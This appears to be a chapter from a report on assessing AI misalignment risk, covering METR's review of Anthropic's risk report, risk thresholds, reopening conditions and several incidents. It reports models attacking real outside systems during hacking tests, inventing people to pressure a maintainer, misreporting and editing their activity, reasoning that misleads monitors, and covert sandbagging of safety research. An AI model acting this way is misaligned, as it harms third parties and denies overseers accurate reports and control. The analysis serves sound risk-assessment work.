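*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the August argument. The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight", and they used no evidence beyond the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording and improved part of its method, but did not change its conclusions.

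Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They believed this mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

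Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This limits how much reassurance the agreement between METR and Anthropic provides.

METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's section on automated research in November. It saw the private report and extensive non-public data, so it could check the company's reasoning against the data. It was also allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Nobody has published a comparable check of the misalignment argument, where the most important evidence is about how well Anthropic's monitors work in practice.

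METR's reason for agreeing also differs from the one that the structure of Anthropic's argument suggests. The August formula multiplies the chance of misalignment by its expected harm and the share that gets past the safeguards, so the argument appears to rest on several barriers. If the risk is low mainly because of limited ability, the other barriers add much less protection than the formula implies. The rating could then stop being justified once a model can carry out a long covert plan, even if Anthropic's training and monitoring are as good as they were in August.

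## Deciding whether the risk is acceptable and when to reopen the case

METR and Anthropic agreed in 2026 that the risk from misalignment was probably low. A rating like that leads to a decision only if someone has decided how much risk is too much. Whoever sets that limit also needs to decide what would make them reopen the case, because the evidence behind the rating keeps changing.

### Numbers, thresholds and words

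The most explicit kind of limit is a maximum yearly probability for a stated harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers changes to reactors, uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage. Buhl and colleagues give an example limit for AI in the same form, one in ten million per year. Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk from records of how often pumps and valves fail. An AI company has no comparable records of sabotage, so it can state a precise limit but can't estimate the risk nearly as precisely.

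Suppose the company with the coding agent decides to accept a backdoor risk of up to 1% a year. Its basic estimate was 0.15%. Allowing for uncertainty in the four figures and for a flawed risk model raised this to 0.85%, which is still under the limit. Allowing for a 10% chance that the agent recognised its tests gave 1.9%, which is over it. The company therefore has to decide in advance which corrections count, or it will be tempted to stop correcting while still under the limit. A limit for each company also doesn't limit the total number of backdoors. If 10,000 companies each ran a risk of 1%, about 100 would have a backdoor each year.

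AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which commit them to stronger safeguards, or to a halt, once a model has a specified ability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, compared companies' published cyberattack thresholds.

| Company | A model crosses the threshold if it can | Compared with |
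|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("Critical") | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal | Nothing |
| Google | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Attacks without the model |
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them | Publicly available research and tools |
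| Microsoft | Give low- to medium-skilled attackers "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive attacks | Attacks without the model |

Meta defined its thresholds by outcome, such as large-scale fraud, while Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had not yet set any for cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues found that many thresholds rely only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and have little empirical basis. They want thresholds to be quantitative, even if uncertain, so that a company can tell when it is getting close to one, but they don't propose a figure. They suggest using a Bayesian network that combines test scores with evidence about attackers and defences, and they illustrate this with phishing.

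A company can test for an ability more easily than it can estimate a probability, but a capability threshold covers only one link in the path to harm. In the backdoor example, the basic estimate would stay under 1% even if the agent were certain to be capable of building a backdoor. A rise in propensity or evasion could increase the risk more, and a company that watched only capability would miss it. Capability thresholds make most sense when assessors can't estimate the other links and so treat them as certain.

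Crossing a threshold doesn't determine whether a model should be released. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks, but launched it with filters meant to block them. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

Verbal ratings can cover a whole pathway, but it is hard to know what decisions should follow from them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes Anthropic's April judgement that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Nobody outside the company can tell from this, or from the later change from "very low" to "low", how many more increases it would accept.

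Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable but sets rules for how to decide. For each severe risk, a company must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and it may add propensities or estimates of risk. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards work less well than expected. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The Code sets no maximum probability, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different risks. But they must give the regulator their reasons, which makes a lax limit easier to challenge.

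### Absolute and marginal risk

Three of the four thresholds in the table depend on what attackers could do without the model. *Absolute risk* is the total risk once the model is in use. *Marginal risk* is the risk the model adds to a baseline, such as the risk if the company had kept its old tools. The invented figures below illustrate both tests for two companies that each want to adopt a new coding agent. Both companies limit total risk to 1% and the increase to 0.1 percentage points.

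| | Backdoor risk before | Backdoor risk after | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with good security | 0.01% | 0.15% | Passes | Fails (0.14 points) |
| Company with poor security | 1.50% | 1.52% | Fails | Passes (0.02 points) |

The case for looking at marginal risk is that rejecting the agent would barely help the second company, which needs to fix its existing security. But the baseline is hard to choose. If two developers release equally dangerous models in the same month, each can argue that its own model adds nothing because attackers could use the other one. Small increases also add up. Twenty updates that each add 0.08 points would all pass the test for increases, but together they would add 1.6 points.

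The nuclear guidance deals with this by combining the tests. If a change adds less than one in a million per year to the chance of core damage, the Commission will normally consider it without requiring a calculation of the total. It will consider an increase of between one in a million and one in 100,000 only if the total stays below one in 10,000, and it would not normally consider a larger increase. Operators also have to track the cumulative effect of their changes. AI developers could adopt the same structure even if their numbers were much rougher, as long as they kept the original baseline across releases.

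### Deciding in advance what would reopen the case

UK AISI used to let models reach the open internet during hacking tests so that they could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models. In July 2026, models used that access to target real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledged that the institute "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". If UK AISI had set a written condition for reviewing the judgment, such as a particular score on its own hacking tests, it might have done the review sooner.

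The EU Code requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must update their report if something seriously undermines it. The Code's examples include new tools, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident involving that model or a similar one. For the backdoor, the conditions might look like this (the figures are invented):

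| Link | Observation that reopens the case | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent completes the stand-in task once, or gets new tools | Sets capability to 1 until further tests justify less |
| Propensity | Staff confirm one attempt to hide harmful code, or the agent oversteps its instructions in more than 1% of sampled tasks | Stops unsupervised work and investigates |
| Opportunity | Someone proposes giving the agent access to more code or to the open internet | Recalculates before granting access |
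| Evasion of oversight | Reviewers miss more than one in five planted backdoors, or staff discover an incident over a month old | Uses the new miss rate and searches old records again |

Writing down the conditions for reopening the case in advance makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. It also forces the assessors to decide which evidence their conclusion depends on. If they can't name any observation that would change a figure, they probably had no evidence for it.

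The case also needs an expiry date, because abilities and methods of attack improve even when nobody reports an incident. If the risk doubles every d months, an estimate r reaches a limit L after

d × log₂(L / r) months

If the estimated risk doubled every four months (an invented rate), the basic estimate of 0.15% would reach the 1% limit in about eleven months, and the corrected estimate of 0.85% would reach it in about four weeks. The EU Code generally requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, which would be far too slow in the second case. The Institute for Security and Technology goes further and argues for recurrent authorisation, supported by live data on what the model is doing. Frequent revision seems practical, at least for small changes, since Anthropic revised its April report on Mythos Preview within three days.

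#### When the model changes

A new model requires new estimates for capability, propensity and evasion, and the results can vary greatly between tests. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, a 200-fold improvement. But when Anthropic recreated one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 30%, less than a threefold improvement.

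The scenarios differed, and in the UK exercises Mythos 5.1 suspected an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did. An assessor who used the 200-fold figure would be choosing the more favorable of two results without knowing why they differ. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released the model without submitting it to the institute. The institute's figures therefore came out only after the release.

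### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

The four Anthropic incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems happened during hacking exercises built by one external partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have got online, and found three incidents. It had overlooked another set of transcripts in which models had internet access. Staff discovered this set in August while collecting material for METR, and found the fourth incident in it.

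This matters mainly for evasion of oversight, but it also weakens any argument that relies on a clean record. The first scan caught three of the four known incidents, or 75%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. If assessors see a 10% chance of a hidden incident and then a search finds nothing, that chance falls to 0.6% for a search that catches 95% of incidents, but only to 2.7% for one that catches 75%.

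Anthropic's wider search restores some confidence. It flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude's review of those found all four incidents again. However, finding incidents that staff already know about is a fairly easy test, and a search for internet access could miss a backdoor in Anthropic's own code. UK AISI also rescanned about 40,000 of its past transcripts after the July incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

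Anthropic then checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, did so reliably. But the monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that a monitor flagged 1% of actions when it read the reasoning and about 50% when it didn't. Repeated attempts would not help such a monitor much, because the same claim could mislead it each time.

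For the backdoor, raising the evasion figure from 0.2 to 0.3 seems reasonable, which increases the basic estimate from 0.15% to 0.23%. A company that relies entirely on monitors that read the model's reasoning should raise the evasion figure much more.

#### A changed explanation

On 30 July, Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. If so, the problem was mainly in a different link, opportunity, and closing the internet connection would fix it. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

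It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on with the task. Part of the evidence comes from a test that showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly acknowledged signs of the real internet in only about 1% of cases. On this view, propensity is also part of the problem, and fixing the connection would not remove it.

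The security expert Bruce Schneier put more weight on poor security, according to *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two views are compatible because the harm required both an open connection and a model willing to misuse it. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. METR has agreed to investigate them independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

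### Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs

UK AISI's July test ran with open internet access and no filters, so Mythos 5 almost certainly had the opportunity to act against outsiders. The 9 of 43 runs (21%) in which it did so are therefore mainly evidence about propensity. The 95% range for that rate is roughly 10% to 36%, and the true range is wider because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

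In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. XenoSpectrum reports that when someone pointed out the problem, the model called it an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. A human reviewer refused it. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

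UK AISI thinks the agent did all this to complete its task. Errors in some of the instructions had made the challenge appear impossible by permitted means, which may have encouraged the model to try others. The errors can't be the whole explanation, because the model sometimes behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found no attempt to evade oversight in its own four incidents. In the UK incident, however, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless once people challenged it.

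The two investigations also give different impressions of how well a plain instruction works as a barrier. In Anthropic's reconstruction, one unambiguous line saying that the target was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Järviniemi and colleagues made as many as 16 changes to the model's summary of its own work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person, and the model still attacked in every sample. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. These results don't contradict each other, because the incidents and the placement of the warnings differed. But a safety case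 shouldn't treat an instruction given early in a long task as a strong barrier.

#### How far to raise propensity

For a hacking test with open internet access and no filters, assessors should largely replace their earlier beliefs with the observed rate. Anthropic's pre-release tests had found that Mythos 5 behaved roughly like Opus 4.8. In the institute's later simulations, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 8%, although Opus 4.8's runs often reached a length limit, which may have lowered its rate. The pre-release comparison evidently missed a large difference in this kind of behaviour.

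The increase for ordinary coding should be much smaller, and it depends on how often the agent will face a similar situation. If there is a 25% chance that it will do so during the year, and if any misconduct would take the form of a backdoor, the finding adds

0.25 × 0.21 ≈ 0.05

That doubles propensity from 0.05 to 0.1. The second assumption is cautious, since a stuck agent could misbehave in many other ways. With evasion also raised to 0.3, the basic estimate becomes 0.45%. The same corrections as before, for uncertainty and a flawed risk model, raise it to about 1.5%, so a company that had set a 1% limit would have to stop and reopen the case.

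It would then be safer to limit the model's opportunity to cause harm than to hope the next model behaves better. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) takes this approach: test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitors that can block actions during a run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's response to both sets of incidents. Anthropic has since set requirements for outside testers to meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

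### Worse work on safety research

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when the work was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

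OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Many of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI said that openly refusing these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause.

For the evasion link, it matters whether a model refuses openly or underperforms covertly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier models for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed case, but two Claude models frequently refused to take part. Staff can see a refusal and give the work to someone else. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's underperformance, so staff could have taken poor results to mean that the research idea was bad.

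For the pathway that Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, the finding largely settles whether Astra will sometimes underperform, but not how much harm this does or whether anyone would notice. Astra completed nearly 40% fewer items on these tasks, which is a lot if the company depends on the model for its safety research. The figure may not hold for all safety work, because the effect may be concentrated in tasks the model objects to.

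The finding also affects capability tests, since a model might have similar doubts about a test that asks it to build something dangerous. If it held back to the same extent, its true score would be 1.6 times the measured one. An agent that completed 7% of the stand-in backdoor tasks might be able to complete 11%, which is above a 10% threshold. That is a reason for a safety margin of at least a factor of 1.6, unless other evidence shows that the model was trying.

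#### Conflicting evidence about Astra

OpenAI views Astra's alignment favourably overall. In OpenAI's test based on an earlier incident, Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. OpenAI also says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But in simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders more often than Sol did, in 32% of runs against 7%.

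It is hard to know which of these results to trust. In 89% of runs in the UK simulations, Astra said that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently with a real target. But its good results may have the same weakness, since the newsletter Transformer reports that Astra voiced much more awareness of being tested than Sol did, and that the evaluator Apollo Research therefore considered its own tests of limited use.

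A company whose coding agent runs on Astra might therefore leave propensity at 0.05, because reluctance to do objectionable research is weak evidence that a model would plant a backdoor. It should raise capability to perhaps 0.4, in case the agent held back in tests, and evasion to 0.3, because OpenAI's monitors missed most of the underperformance. These changes double the basic estimate to 0.3%. After the same corrections, the estimate is about 1.2%, which is over the limit. Halving the agent's access to important code would bring it back to 0.85%. A company using GPT-5.6 Sol would have little reason to change its figures on this evidence.
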